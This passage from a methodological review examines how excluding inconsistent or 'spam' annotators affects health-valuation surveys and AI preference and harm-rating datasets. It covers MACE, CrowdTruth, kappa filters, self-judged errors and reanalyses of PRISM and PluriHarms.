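Younger people and those with higher incomes or more education had higher scores. Among people with similar incomes and education, a score one standard deviation higher went with 15% to 19% more household wealth. The test accepts any stable ranking of the mixtures, so unusual tastes cannot explain the low scores. Choi and colleagues list other reasons why someone might fail, including slips, simple rules for difficult choices, and circumstances that change what the person wants. They also point out that a simple rule can make someone look consistent without reflecting what they prefer. Similarly, an annotator who always picks the longer answer passes a transitivity check.

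Choi and colleagues interpret the scores as a sign of general decision-making ability, but later evidence makes this doubtful. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, gave a similar task to 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain and calculated how consistent their meat and vegetable purchases had been over two years. The two scores were uncorrelated. Seasons, discounts and chance affect what people buy, so the shopping scores may be a poor measure of ability. But even when 302 other customers completed three experimental tasks, on risk, sharing money and food, their scores were only moderately correlated across tasks. An annotator who is consistent about one kind of question may therefore be much less consistent about another, so teams should be wary of reusing a score from a different task.

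### Errors that come from the interviewer

Yang and colleagues studied who was responsible for inconsistent answers. In their survey, 20 interviewers visited public places in five Chinese cities and asked 1,296 people to value ten health states each. While 44% of respondents gave at least one logically inconsistent pair of values, only 74 people were severely inconsistent, with errors that were both frequent and large.

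Interviewers accounted for part of the inconsistency. One interviewer's respondents had about seven times the risk of severe inconsistency as the median interviewer's. Severe cases were rare, so this estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 2 to 28. Interviewers also improved with practice, as their later interviews contained fewer errors. Slight inconsistency was more common when interviewers spent less time on the practice question, which asked respondents to value life in a wheelchair.

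Men's relative risk of severe inconsistency was more than twice women's, but age and education made no significant difference. Earlier surveys elsewhere had found more errors among older and less educated people, while one in China had found more among the young and well educated. So the same kinds of people don't fail in every survey. The difficulty of the task and how well it is explained seem to influence who struggles.

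A later version of the survey protocol cut the inconsistency rate from 11% to 3%. Its changes included monitoring each interviewer's work. Most annotators have no interviewer, but they have written instructions, training and examples. If annotators given one version of the instructions fail far more often than others, it makes more sense to rewrite the instructions than to remove the annotators.

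### When exclusion changes little

Exclusion made almost no difference in two of the discrete choice experiments, Föhn's and the one in *Understanding rational non-adherence to medications* (Laba, Brien and Jan, 2012). Laba and colleagues asked 161 Australians which of two long-term medicines they would rather keep taking. Of these respondents, 91% passed the dominance test and 77% passed the repeat check. When the researchers reran the analysis without those who failed the dominance test, the estimates did not change. Leaving out those who failed the repeat check made the estimates less precise, but the relative importance of the attributes stayed the same. They kept everyone, citing the warnings against deletion.

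We would expect this if the people who fail have similar preferences to everyone else but answer less carefully, because random errors make every attribute seem to matter less without changing the order of importance. But with only 161 respondents, Laba and colleagues could easily have missed a modest difference in preferences between those who passed and those who failed.

### When exclusion changes a lot

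Time trade-off results can be far more sensitive, because the size of each value matters as well as the order. In the Canadian survey, 2,033 people each valued five health states online. Bansback and colleagues removed 888 of them, or 44%, for at least one of three reasons:

- they gave all five states the same value
- they rated four or five of the states worse than death
- they gave two or more logically inconsistent pairs of values

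Adding the excluded respondents back lowers the value of state 21111 (moderate mobility problems only) from 0.843 to 0.493. Curing someone of these problems for ten years would then gain 5.1 QALYs instead of 1.6. The values of 225 of the 243 health states change by more than 0.1.

The removed respondents must have valued state 21111 at about 0.04 on average, which would make moderate mobility problems almost as bad as death. They are unlikely to have meant this. They also reported more difficulty understanding the task than the other respondents did. Many of them therefore probably misunderstood it, and the case for removing some respondents from this survey is strong.

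The rules may still have removed sincere answers. They excluded 527 people for rating at least four of their five states worse than death, and some of these people may hold that view. To choose the rules, Bansback and colleagues started with respondents who had no apparent problems and admitted others as long as the average values stayed much the same. This procedure removes people who disagree with the initial group, so it creates part of the large gap between the results with and without exclusions. In a simple test, 140 people had said they would rather spend ten years in ill health than ten years in full health, but the final rules did not exclude anyone for this alone.

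The respondents who were removed and those who were kept had similar ages, incomes and levels of education, although 52% of those removed were men, compared with 46% of those kept. A team that checked only the demographic balance of its sample would have seen little change, even though the exclusions had changed the results substantially. Such a check can also miss the loss of minority preferences when the people who hold them are spread across demographic groups.

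The English survey excluded far fewer respondents. *New methods for modelling EQ-5D-5L value sets* (Feng, Devlin and colleagues, 2017) removed 84 of 996, or 8%. Of these, 23 had given all ten states the same value, and 61 had valued the worst possible state no lower than the mildest state they saw. Having trained interviewers visit people at home probably reduced inconsistent answers, but the exclusion rules were also more lenient than the Canadian ones.

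Feng and colleagues removed these 84 people only from the time trade-off data and kept all 996 in the accompanying discrete choice experiment. Someone who cannot handle one task may manage another. They also adjusted their model to accommodate some odd-looking answers. For example, 150 people had given a value of exactly 0 to several states of different severity, as if unwilling to call any state worse than death. The model treats each of these answers as "0 or lower", which keeps the respondents in the data without treating the states as equally bad.

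### Keeping a view without using the answers

A survey about skin disease went furthest in separating unusual views from careless answers. In *Assessment of health state utilities in dermatology*, Ruzsa, Rencz and Brodszky (2022) asked Hungarians online how many of ten remaining years of life they would give up to be free of various skin conditions. Respondents gave 21% of their answers within five seconds, and many rated a milder condition as worse than the most severe one.

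| Step | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Initial sample | 2,001 |
| Would give up no time for any condition ("non-traders"), set aside | −317 |
| Gave another identical value to all five conditions | −296 |
| Answered too fast or too inconsistently | −656 |
| Used only two values, with the higher one for the worst condition | −207 |
| Left for the main analysis | 525 |

The main analysis thus kept 525 of the 1,684 people who were not non-traders. Ruzsa and colleagues treated the non-traders differently because a refusal to trade away any life may express an ethical or religious conviction. Their answers contain no information about which skin condition is worse, so they are useless for the main analysis, but they do say something about how the public values life. Ruzsa and colleagues therefore added them back at the end:

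final value = w × 1 + (1 − w) × (value among the other respondents)

Here w is the share of non-traders, each of whom values every condition at 1. The published figures imply that w is about 16% (317 of 2,001), which raises the average for the worst condition from 0.50 to 0.58. If Ruzsa and colleagues had used the non-traders' share of the 842 people who remained after screening, w would have been 38% and the average 0.69. When a filter removes most people with one view and nobody with another, the second view gains weight unless the researchers weight the views by their original shares.

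Some non-traders may have had no firm conviction and just left the answer at "no time" because they saw little difference between the conditions. The share who refused to trade ranged from 8% to 27% depending on which conditions respondents saw, and it tended to be higher when the conditions were more alike. Refusals based on a fixed ethical rule should not depend on how similar the conditions are.

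The exclusions slightly changed the makeup of the sample. The share of graduates rose from 18.9% to 22.0%, and the share of people over 45 from 56.5% to 60.8%. Recruitment affected the makeup much more. Only 5.7% of the initial sample had no more than primary education, compared with 28% of Hungarian adults, and screening reduced this to 4.4%. In Canada, fewer than 1% of respondents had not finished secondary school, compared with 17% of the population.

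### Comparing different rules

Different exclusion rules can push a result in opposite directions. In *Estimation of Health State Utility Values in Fabry Disease*, Hughes, Lenny and colleagues (2023) asked 1,175 people in the UK to value health states caused by a rare inherited disease, and tested seven sets of exclusion rules. The values were highest when people who failed to rate the mildest state as the best were excluded, and lowest under a stricter rule that also excluded people who answered very fast or gave every state the same value. The average values kept the expected order from mild to severe under all seven sets. The choice of rules therefore matters for calculating the value of a treatment, but not for ranking the states. Hughes and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on what counts as an inconsistent answer or when to exclude one.

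In *Exclusion Criteria as Measurements I*, Dewitt, Fischhoff and colleagues (2019) applied ten common exclusion rules to a survey of 1,164 Americans to see whom the rules removed. The rules did not always do what their users intended. Researchers often justify removing very high and very low values as getting rid of aberrant answers. But people who gave very high values differed systematically from those who gave very low ones, which suggests that the two groups had different reasons for their answers. Dewitt and colleagues conclude that rules meant to remove poor answers may remove deliberate but unusual ones. The companion article, *Exclusion Criteria as Measurements II* (2019), shows that the rules also affect some areas of health more than others, so the choice of rule could make one treatment look better value than another.

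Laba, Bansback, Hughes and their colleagues report results with and without exclusions, which shows readers how much the results depend on the exclusion rule. If the two sets of results differ, researchers need other evidence to decide which is right, such as whether the removed answers are believable or how respondents explain them when asked.

Similar averages before and after filtering do not prove that a filter is harmless. Suppose 5% of respondents value a health state 0.4 lower than everyone else, and a filter removes half of them and nobody else. The average rises by only 0.01, which few researchers would notice. To detect the loss, they would have to keep the excluded answers and compare removal rates among people with different views.

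## Tests on data where the bad annotators or errors are known

Comparing removal rates in this way requires data that still contain the excluded annotators, and few datasets do. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, considered 22 datasets for a test of spam filters and could use only two. Some of the others, including the preference datasets MultiPref and HelpSteer2, had no record of which annotators were spam. Some were no longer available, and in some, screening had removed only one person.

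Two datasets are usable. For the first, DICES-350, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 Americans judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Each annotator's answers added up to a verdict of safe, unsafe or unsure, and the team marked 19 annotators as low quality. The second is a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers about their working conditions, by Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*. Fleisig and colleagues used 16 of its questions, answered on a seven-point scale, and counted 40 of the 207 workers as spam annotators.

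### How the filters score an annotator

All three filters in the test measure how well an annotator's labels fit with other people's, and none checks transitivity or any other kind of self-consistency.

MACE, a statistical model from 2013, assumes that every item has one correct label. On each item, an annotator either gives that label, with probability θ, or spams, with probability 1 − θ. When spamming, they draw a label from a personal habit, such as "safe" 90% of the time and "unsafe" 10%. If h(a) is the share of label *a* in the habit, then:

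P(label a) = θ + (1 − θ)h(a) if a is correct, and (1 − θ)h(a) if it is not

With θ = 0.7 and the habit above, someone labels an unsafe conversation "unsafe" 73% of the time. Nobody knows the correct labels, the habits or the values of θ in advance, so the software searches for the combination that best fits all the labels. The filter then removes the annotators with the lowest θ. The model does not allow for sincere minority views, so if a careful annotator departs from the supposedly correct label on 30% of items, those labels can only be treated as spam, and her θ comes out at about 0.7 or lower.

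CrowdTruth makes more allowance for unclear items. Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *CrowdTruth 2.0*, write each judgement as a list of zeros and ones, with one place per possible label. They compare lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. An annotator's quality score is a product:

quality = (average similarity to each other annotator) × (average similarity to the others' combined labels)

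Suppose the nine other annotators split eight to one on every item. Without the weights described below, an annotator who always sides with the eight scores 0.89 × 0.99 = 0.88, and one who always sides with the lone dissenter scores 0.11 × 0.12 = 0.01. If the nine split five to four, the scores are 0.43 and 0.28, so disagreeing with the majority lowers a score less on contested items. The full method also gives more weight to items on which people agree and to comparisons with high-scoring annotators. These scores depend on each other, so the software starts them all at 1 and recalculates them until they settle.

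The last filter uses Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two people for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two annotators who each call 60% of conversations safe and the rest unsafe would agree on 52% by chance. If they actually agree on 70%, their kappa is 0.38. The filter averages each annotator's kappa with every other annotator and removes the annotators with the lowest averages.

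All three filters would put Ines, whose consistent ranking is the reverse of the majority's, at or near the bottom.

Low agreement with the majority is common among annotators. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) calculated each annotator's kappa with the majority label on eight tasks. Of the 82 annotators who judged whether a text expresses disgust, 27 scored below 0.3. About 450 of the 1,481 who judged whether a text is positive or negative had similarly low agreement. Prabhakaran and colleagues accept that some of these people may have been careless, but it is unlikely that a third of all the annotators were.

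They also compared demographic groups on the second task. White annotators averaged 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37, a statistically significant difference. Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant. The racial gap is small compared with the spread within each group (a standard deviation of about 0.26), but a filter could still magnify it. If the scores followed a bell curve, a cut-off of 0.1 would remove about 11% of the White annotators and 16% of the Black annotators.

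### What the filters removed

Fleisig and colleagues ranked the annotators by each filter's score, removed the lowest-scoring ones, and counted how many people were correctly classified as spam or genuine. Removing nobody gives an accuracy of 85% on DICES-350 and 81% on the survey, because those are the percentages of annotators who are genuine. A filter improves on this only if more than half of the people it removes are spam annotators.

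On DICES-350, MACE and kappa met this standard as long as they removed fewer than 10% of annotators. Accuracy peaked when they removed the lowest 2% to 4%, which is three to five people. Even if all five were spam annotators, 14 of the 19 spam annotators would remain. CrowdTruth's accuracy quickly fell below that of removing nobody. On the survey, no filter did better than removing nobody, so at every cut-off at least half of the people each filter removed were genuine.

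The researchers also measured how far filtering moved each item's average label from the average among genuine annotators. On the survey, this error changed little while the filters removed fewer than 5% of annotators, and then grew. On DICES-350, it grew much faster with CrowdTruth than with the other filters. CrowdTruth also reduced the variety of labels most, as expected of a filter that removes dissenters. Fleisig and colleagues conclude that removing fewer than 5% of annotators works best.

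That limit leaves most of the spam in, but removing more annotators can distort the results more. Suppose 34 of the 104 genuine annotators in DICES-350 (33%) call a conversation unsafe. If 14 spam annotators who always answer "safe" stay in the data, the share falls to 29%. If a filter removes all 14 but also removes ten of the 34, the share falls to 26%. The 5% figure comes from only two datasets, both with 15% to 19% spam, so it is better treated as a warning than as a rule for other projects.

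*NUTMEG* (2025) uses synthetic data with known opinions to test a newer method, meant to estimate minority opinions instead of treating them as errors. The method's estimates of the minority's opinion became less accurate as spam increased, and smaller groups needed more annotators per item. One reason is that many items get no judgements from a small group. If a group makes up 10% of annotators, it will be missing from 73% of items when three people judge each one, and from 21% when 15 people do. For those items, any statistical method can only guess the group's opinion from its members' other answers.

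### Random and fixed spam

To find out why the filters missed so many spam annotators, Fleisig and colleagues measured the entropy of each person's answers, which is 0 for someone who always gives the same answer and highest for someone who uses every option equally often. Most spam annotators were indistinguishable from genuine ones. Those who stood out, mainly in DICES-350, had unusually low entropy, meaning they answered less randomly than genuine annotators. But filters based on agreement work best against people who answer more randomly.

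The researchers then replaced the real spam annotators with synthetic ones. In one version, the synthetic annotators answered at random, and all three filters clearly beat keeping everyone in both datasets. Accuracy was highest when the filters removed as many people as there were spam annotators. In the other version, every synthetic annotator always gave the most common answer in the dataset. MACE identified them perfectly on DICES-350, but CrowdTruth and kappa failed there, and all three failed on the survey.

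MACE can detect a fixed answering habit if the correct answer varies from item to item, because the habit then produces visible mistakes. In the survey, the same answer was the most common one for most questions. MACE treated this answer as correct nearly every time, so it rated the people who always gave it as perfectly competent and the genuine annotators as less competent.

Fleisig and colleagues attribute the other failures to the high agreement that someone can reach by always giving the most common answer. This explains CrowdTruth's result but should apply less to kappa, because someone who always gives one answer has a kappa of exactly 0 with anyone whose answers vary, while genuine annotators who agree beyond chance score higher. Kappa may have failed because its formula divides zero by zero when two people both give the same single answer throughout. Software that leaves such scores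 undefined may never rank these annotators lowest. This would also fit kappa's better performance on the real spam in DICES-350, where fewer people would have had identical answers.

An earlier study of Wikipedia comments, *Characterising and Mitigating Aggregation-Bias in Crowdsourced Toxicity Annotations* (Balayn, Mavridis and colleagues, 2018), found the same kind of spam. Most spam annotators kept using the same non-toxic label. Since most comments were not toxic, these annotators agreed with the majority unusually often, which made a perfect record of agreement suspicious. After the researchers removed 50 suspected spam annotators, only 0.09% of the rest, or about four people, agreed with the majority every time.

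### What this suggests for a transitivity check

Neither dataset could be used to test a transitivity check, because people who rate items one at a time cannot produce a cycle. The following is therefore an inference from the results above and the mathematics of cycles.

Like the agreement filters, a transitivity check works better against random spam than against a fixed habit. An annotator who always picks the longer answer, for example, never produces a cycle. In a hypothetical group of 100 annotators, 85 are careful but make mistakes on 10% of pairs, 5 click at random and 10 always pick the longer answer. Each judges 20 separate triads, and the team removes everyone with a TSR below 0.8. On average, this removes about three of the random clickers, none of the ten who pick the longer answer, and two or three of the careful annotators. About 12 of the 15 spam annotators remain, and the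 check classifies hardly more people correctly than removing nobody would.

The check works better when most spam is random clicking, but the presence of low-entropy annotators in DICES-350 suggests that much recognisable spam is not random.

Unlike the three filters, a transitivity check does not penalise disagreement with the majority, so a team might still use it alongside other signals. Fleisig and colleagues recommend adding test questions with clear answers, or information such as working time, to filters that use only labels.

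### How the teams identified spam

The "known" spam annotators failed an earlier quality check, but nobody confirmed that they were careless. Aroyo and colleagues looked for annotators who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Anyone who gave every conversation the same label has an entropy of 0, so the finding that identifiable spam annotators are less random partly reflects how the team looked for them.

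Someone could sincerely label all 350 conversations safe. That would be extreme, since experts considered about a fifth of them extremely harmful. But the annotators were generally more lenient than the experts. For 30% of the conversations, the expert label was unsafe while most annotators said safe. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that distinguishing sincere disagreement from error needs more work.

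Speed is also an uncertain sign of carelessness. For each annotator, the team calculated how many conversations took less than half, a third or a quarter of the median time. In Huang and colleagues' survey, 41.5% of respondents said that when a task sets a minimum time, they spend the extra time on other things, and 22.4% said that someone had unfairly rejected their work for being too fast. The two groups may overlap, but the answers suggest that time limits miss some careless people and penalise some careful ones.

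The published numbers before and after screening show whom the DICES-350 team removed.

| Group | Annotators before screening | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 62 | 5 | 8% |
| Men | 61 | 14 | 23% |
| Asian | 26 | 5 | 19% |
| Black | 29 | 6 | 21% |
| Latine | 22 | 0 | 0% |
| Multiracial | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| White | 30 | 5 | 17% |

Chance would rarely produce a gap as large as the one between men and women. More of the men may have been careless, or more of them may have worked in a way that the checks penalise. A filter that reproduced these 19 exclusions perfectly would also repeat any that were mistaken.

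The survey is a more independent test because its spam labels were not based on the 16 ratings that the filters analysed. Instead, two of the researchers read the written answers and marked people as spam if their text was incoherent, copied the question, gave numbers where none made sense, or was identical to other people's. The filters did worse on this dataset, which suggests that they did well on DICES-350 partly because the criteria for bad annotators there were based on the same labels the filters used. The type of question may also have mattered, since people have good reasons to differ about their own working conditions. Huang and colleagues warned that written answers are becoming a weaker check because people can have a chatbot write them.

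### Asking annotators to judge their own labels

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) looked for individual errors rather than spam annotators, and had the annotators identify the errors themselves. The task was to decide whether one statement follows from another (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Four trained annotators judged 500 pairs of statements that earlier annotators had disagreed about. They could choose several labels for a pair and had to explain each one in a sentence, which produced 1,933 explanations.

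At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations, including their own, without names and judged whether each one made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if every annotator who gave it later rejected their own explanation, and as valid variation if at least one of them still accepted theirs.

In one case, the first statement is that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the second is that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the text gives only the lowest price, and both later stood by that reasoning. A third chose contradiction because the text mentions 5 or 6 cents and not $5, but later rejected that reasoning. The third annotator's label therefore counts as an error, although two of the other three annotators found the reasoning for it sensible.

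Annotators upheld 89% of their own explanations. Removing the rejected labels left an average of 1.5 labels per item and raised agreement between annotators from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect. So errors had caused some of the disagreement, but much of it came from labels that annotators still defended after seeing the alternatives.

This makes it possible to test the assumption that an unpopular label is probably wrong. The four annotators had given 878 different labels across the 500 items, and 129 of these (15%) were errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by how few annotators had chosen them, and 42 of the top 100 were errors. Unpopularity is therefore evidence of error, but a team that deleted those 100 labels would mostly delete ones that an annotator still stood by. Nearly all of the 58 that were not errors came from items with more than one valid label.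 GPT-4, which could also read the explanations, had 46 errors in its top 100. Ranking by the other annotators' verdicts put 47 errors in the top 100.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* reanalyses the same data and compares two definitions of error, a label that departs from the consensus and a label that its own annotator later rejects. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of the first error, but about a third lower odds of the second. A filter based on consensus would therefore act most on the items where annotators were most confident in retrospect. However, the measure of ambiguity came from the annotations themselves, so it is not fully independent of the disagreement it predicts.

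The method depends on people's willingness to admit mistakes. In the reanalysis, the rate of self-rejected labels varied a lot between annotators and hardly at all between items. By this definition, an annotator's error count depends on how strictly they judge their own labels, and anyone who defends every label has made no errors. The study had only four annotators, one of whom was a researcher on the project, so it is hard to say how common very defensive or very strict annotators would be in a large crowd. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) also finds that the four used the labels in different proportions and explained their choices in different styles, and concludes that they are not interchangeable.

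The two rounds took each annotator about 41 hours for 500 items. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) replaced the annotators with language models, which wrote explanations for every plausible label and then scored them for validity. Explanations below a minimum score were discarded. Raising that minimum to about 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, brought the mix of labels closer to that of 100 human annotators. Raising it further made the match worse, probably because valid labels were removed too. The models can judge whether a label is defensible, but not whether a particular annotator meant it. This limitation matters more for preferences, because almost any choice between two decent answers is defensible.

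### Explanations for preferences

Some work on reward models now separates error from disagreement. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) classes logical inconsistencies as annotation errors and filters them out. It keeps differences of judgement that don't change the core preference, and its reward model learns a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single one. The paper defines in advance what counts as an error, whereas Weber-Genzel and colleagues asked their annotators. An annotator who applies several criteria can be logically inconsistent on purpose, and a rule of this kind would treat that inconsistency as noise.

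Asking people to explain their preferences may not be a reliable alternative. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people on Prolific chose between pairs of chatbot answers and then justified each choice. Four times per person, the justification page showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as the one they had selected. Participants did not report the swap in 91% of these cases, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the page showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

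These justifications were about as long as genuine ones and took about as much time to give, so a team could not have used length or time to tell them apart. Some referred to the answer the person had originally chosen, which suggests that those participants partly kept their original preference. The experiment shows that a convincing explanation is weak evidence that someone held the preference before they were asked to explain it. It does not show that the first choices were careless, because participants saw only one answer on the second page, and many may have trusted the label instead of checking it against their memory.

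Weber-Genzel and colleagues' procedure avoids part of this problem, because annotators wrote explanations as they labelled and later judged them mixed with other people's, with no names shown. A version for chatbot data would show both answers again, hide the earlier choice, and ask whether each written reason supports the preference it was given for. Written reasons are not hard to collect. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants could add a note explaining each choice, and the ten who returned three days later could have judged those notes in that session.

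## Reanalyses of AI safety ratings: removing annotators who contradict themselves

Few teams ask annotators to return to judge their own work, so researchers usually have to look for contradictions in ratings collected for another purpose. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) did this with two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*. They argue that many of the ratings do not reflect a real preference, and they estimate how judgements of harm would change if a team kept only the more consistent annotators.

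### Ratings instead of choices

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collected 68,371 ratings from 1,500 people, who talked to 21 language models about topics of their choice. In the opening turn, a participant wrote a message, saw answers from up to four models and rated each one on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100, which the participant did not see. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, and in each later turn the participant rated two answers from that model. Kirk and colleagues chose a slider because it captures how strongly people feel, but accept that it makes each person's scores noisier than a simple choice would.

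In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States to rate 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximally harmful). They excluded eight of 108 people for failing an attention check. The remaining 100 each rated every request once, giving clearly harmful requests an average of 92 and clearly harmless ones an average of 7.

Ratings put answers in order, so a cycle can appear only if the same person rates the same answers more than once. Suppose an annotator gives A 60 and B 50 on Monday, B 70 and C 60 on Tuesday, and C 80 and A 70 on Wednesday. If a team turns each day's ratings into a choice, she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, although no answer's rating moved by more than 20 points. The same instability produces cycles in pairwise data, so unstable ratings are relevant to transitivity checks.

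Inconsistent ratings are not equivalent to intransitive preferences. An annotator who rates everything 20 points higher on Tuesday than on Monday contradicts all of Monday's ratings without changing any preferences. Ratings also provide no evidence about annotators whose preferences form stable cycles because they apply several criteria.

### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues divide responses into four categories and recommend a different treatment for each.

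| Category | Meaning | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference and answers because the task requires it | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a preference on the spot, from whatever stands out | Ask the question better |
| Measurement artifact | The annotator misreads the task, or the question means different things to different people | Fix the question or screen annotators |
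| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real view, perhaps not a firm one | Use for training |

The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse. He found in 1964 that when people answered the same policy question months apart, many of their answers were close to random. The idea of constructed preferences comes from later research on decision-making, which found that the wording of a question or the order of options changed what people chose.

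To apply the categories, Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for people who had given different scores to identical answers from the same model to the same message. They found 44 cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points, with an average gap of 35. In one case, a participant wrote "Hello", the model replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and the participant scored this reply 10, 50 and 100.

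| Content of the message | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed | Artifact | Genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and similar | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual questions | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion or taste | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Ethical or political questions | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Requests to produce something | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 44 | 25 | 14 | 4 | 1 |

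The researchers assigned these categories without explanations from the participants for why their scores differed. They counted the greeting as a non-attitude because they could not think of a preference that would explain scores from 10 to 100. A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model received scores of 87 and 54. They classed this as a constructed preference because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. They take the close link between content and category as evidence that the categories capture something real, but the link exists partly because they used content, among other features, to assign the categories.

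A participant could also have had a reason to rate the same greeting differently. In an opening turn, the greeting appeared next to other models' replies, and its rating may depend on how good those replies were.

In some of the 44 cases, the participant may have seen the identical answers side by side rather than on separate occasions. After the opening turn, PRISM showed two answers from one model to the same message, and models sometimes produce the same text twice. This seems the most likely explanation for a case in which a participant wrote "I disagree. Anyone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person", because few people would type that in two conversations and get an identical answer both times. Someone who sees two identical answers together might rate one and not move the other slider. Four of the published examples include a score of exactly 50, which would fit this explanation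 if the slider started in the middle.

### How often PRISM participants contradicted themselves

The 44 cases cannot show how common contradictions are, because the researchers chose them for their large gaps. The paper also gives two different rates for PRISM. In the main text, 136 of 683 similar pairs (20%) differ by at least 15 points, while an appendix reports 24,138 of 43,933 (55%).

The larger pool probably consists mostly of answers that different models gave to the same opening message. Four answers form six pairs, so PRISM's 8,011 conversations could produce up to about 48,000 such pairs. If so, the 55% is not a rate of contradiction, because participants were supposed to score better answers higher. The 20% has a similar problem, because only 65 of the 136 pairs involved identical answers, and only 44 of those came from the same model.

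A later experiment suggests that people can have lasting preferences and still give noisy ratings. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years and showed them what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave. Of these participants, 92% said the statement still reflected their preferences. The same people then talked to four models at once, rated each conversation and ranked the four models. Their ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite only 68.8% of the time and put roughly four in five pairs of models in the same order.

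These participants gave inconsistent judgements within a single session but still endorsed general wishes they had expressed two years earlier. The 92% may be somewhat inflated, because people easily agree with their own words, and most people in Wu's experiment defended an answer they had rejected. Even so, an unstable score for one answer is weak evidence that the person has no preferences about AI.

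### Similar requests with different ratings

PluriHarms has no repeated requests, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for requests with similar meanings and found seven pairs, three of which they judged to be equivalent. On these three, 17% of the annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. In one pair, both requests asked for ways to defeat a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and one annotator rated one request 100 and the other 0.

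Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that inattention explains this, because the annotators had passed three attention checks and rated the clear cases sensibly. Those checks would miss many people who lapse only occasionally, but the differences between the pairs support their argument. Only 5% of annotators rated two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives more than 30 points apart, compared with 22% for two questions about finding flaws in software and 24% for the reactor requests. A random rating on either Goldman Sachs question would usually create a large gap, so random lapses probably account for no more than about 5 percentage points of the rate on the other pairs.

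The wording may explain the rest, as Ghafouri and colleagues believe, but the requests may also differ in meaning. On average, annotators rated one reactor request 15 points higher than the other. If they had only been unsure, their errors would have tended to cancel out. One request mentions ignoring alarms, while the other is for a plan to increase power output, and some annotators may reasonably have found the first more worrying.

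For the four remaining pairs, a single researcher decided which request was more harmful, and 8% of the paired ratings clearly went the other way. In one of these pairs, the researcher expected a question about a dangerous subject to seem less harmful if the writer gave a protective reason for asking. An annotator who distrusts such reasons would deliberately rate the pair differently and fail the test. A follow-up survey also found different ratings for equivalent requests, but it had only 15 participants, two of whom (13%) were inconsistent.

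### The inconsistency ratio

To score whole annotators, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms requests into themes such as privacy. Three language models assigned the themes, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each annotator and each theme with at least five requests, they calculated:

inconsistency ratio = (variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme) / (average variance of random sets of that annotator's ratings)

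Variance measures how widely numbers spread around their average. Each random set contains as many ratings as the theme. A ratio well below 1 means an annotator's ratings within a theme are closer together than their ratings in general. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a sign of stable preferences, and a ratio near or above 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones.

Suppose three annotators rate the same five privacy requests, and for each of them random sets of five have an average variance of 1,000.

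| Annotator | Ratings, from the mildest request to the most severe | Average | Variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Pete | 50, 90, 10, 70, 30 | 50 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Otto | 70, 75, 80, 75, 70 | 74 | 17.5 | 0.02 |

Nina distinguishes mild requests from severe ones perfectly, while Pete's ratings have little to do with severity. They get the same ratio because variance does not depend on which request received which rating. Otto hardly distinguishes between the requests, yet he looks by far the most consistent. The ratio therefore does not measure contradiction. Transitivity and repeat checks compare judgements that should be consistent with each other, but an annotator can give two different privacy requests very different ratings without contradicting themselves.

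This matters particularly for PluriHarms, because Li and colleagues designed it to vary in severity. They had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 starting requests, from benign to unambiguously harmful. They selected 150 requests across that range, most of them from the middle. If a theme contains both mild and severe requests, a careful annotator's ratings within it should vary widely.

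The paper's statistics suggest that the ratio depends more on the requests than on the people. About half of its variation comes from differences between themes and only about 11% from lasting differences between annotators. Some themes may leave people less sure of their views, but themes that mix mild and severe requests would produce the same pattern.

Annotators differ little from one another. Their average ratio is roughly 0.86, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. Because the researchers split annotators at the median, the "high-inconsistency" half includes many people with ratios below 1. The paper interprets ratios below 1 as meaning that ratings are more structured than random.

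### Noise or a permissive minority

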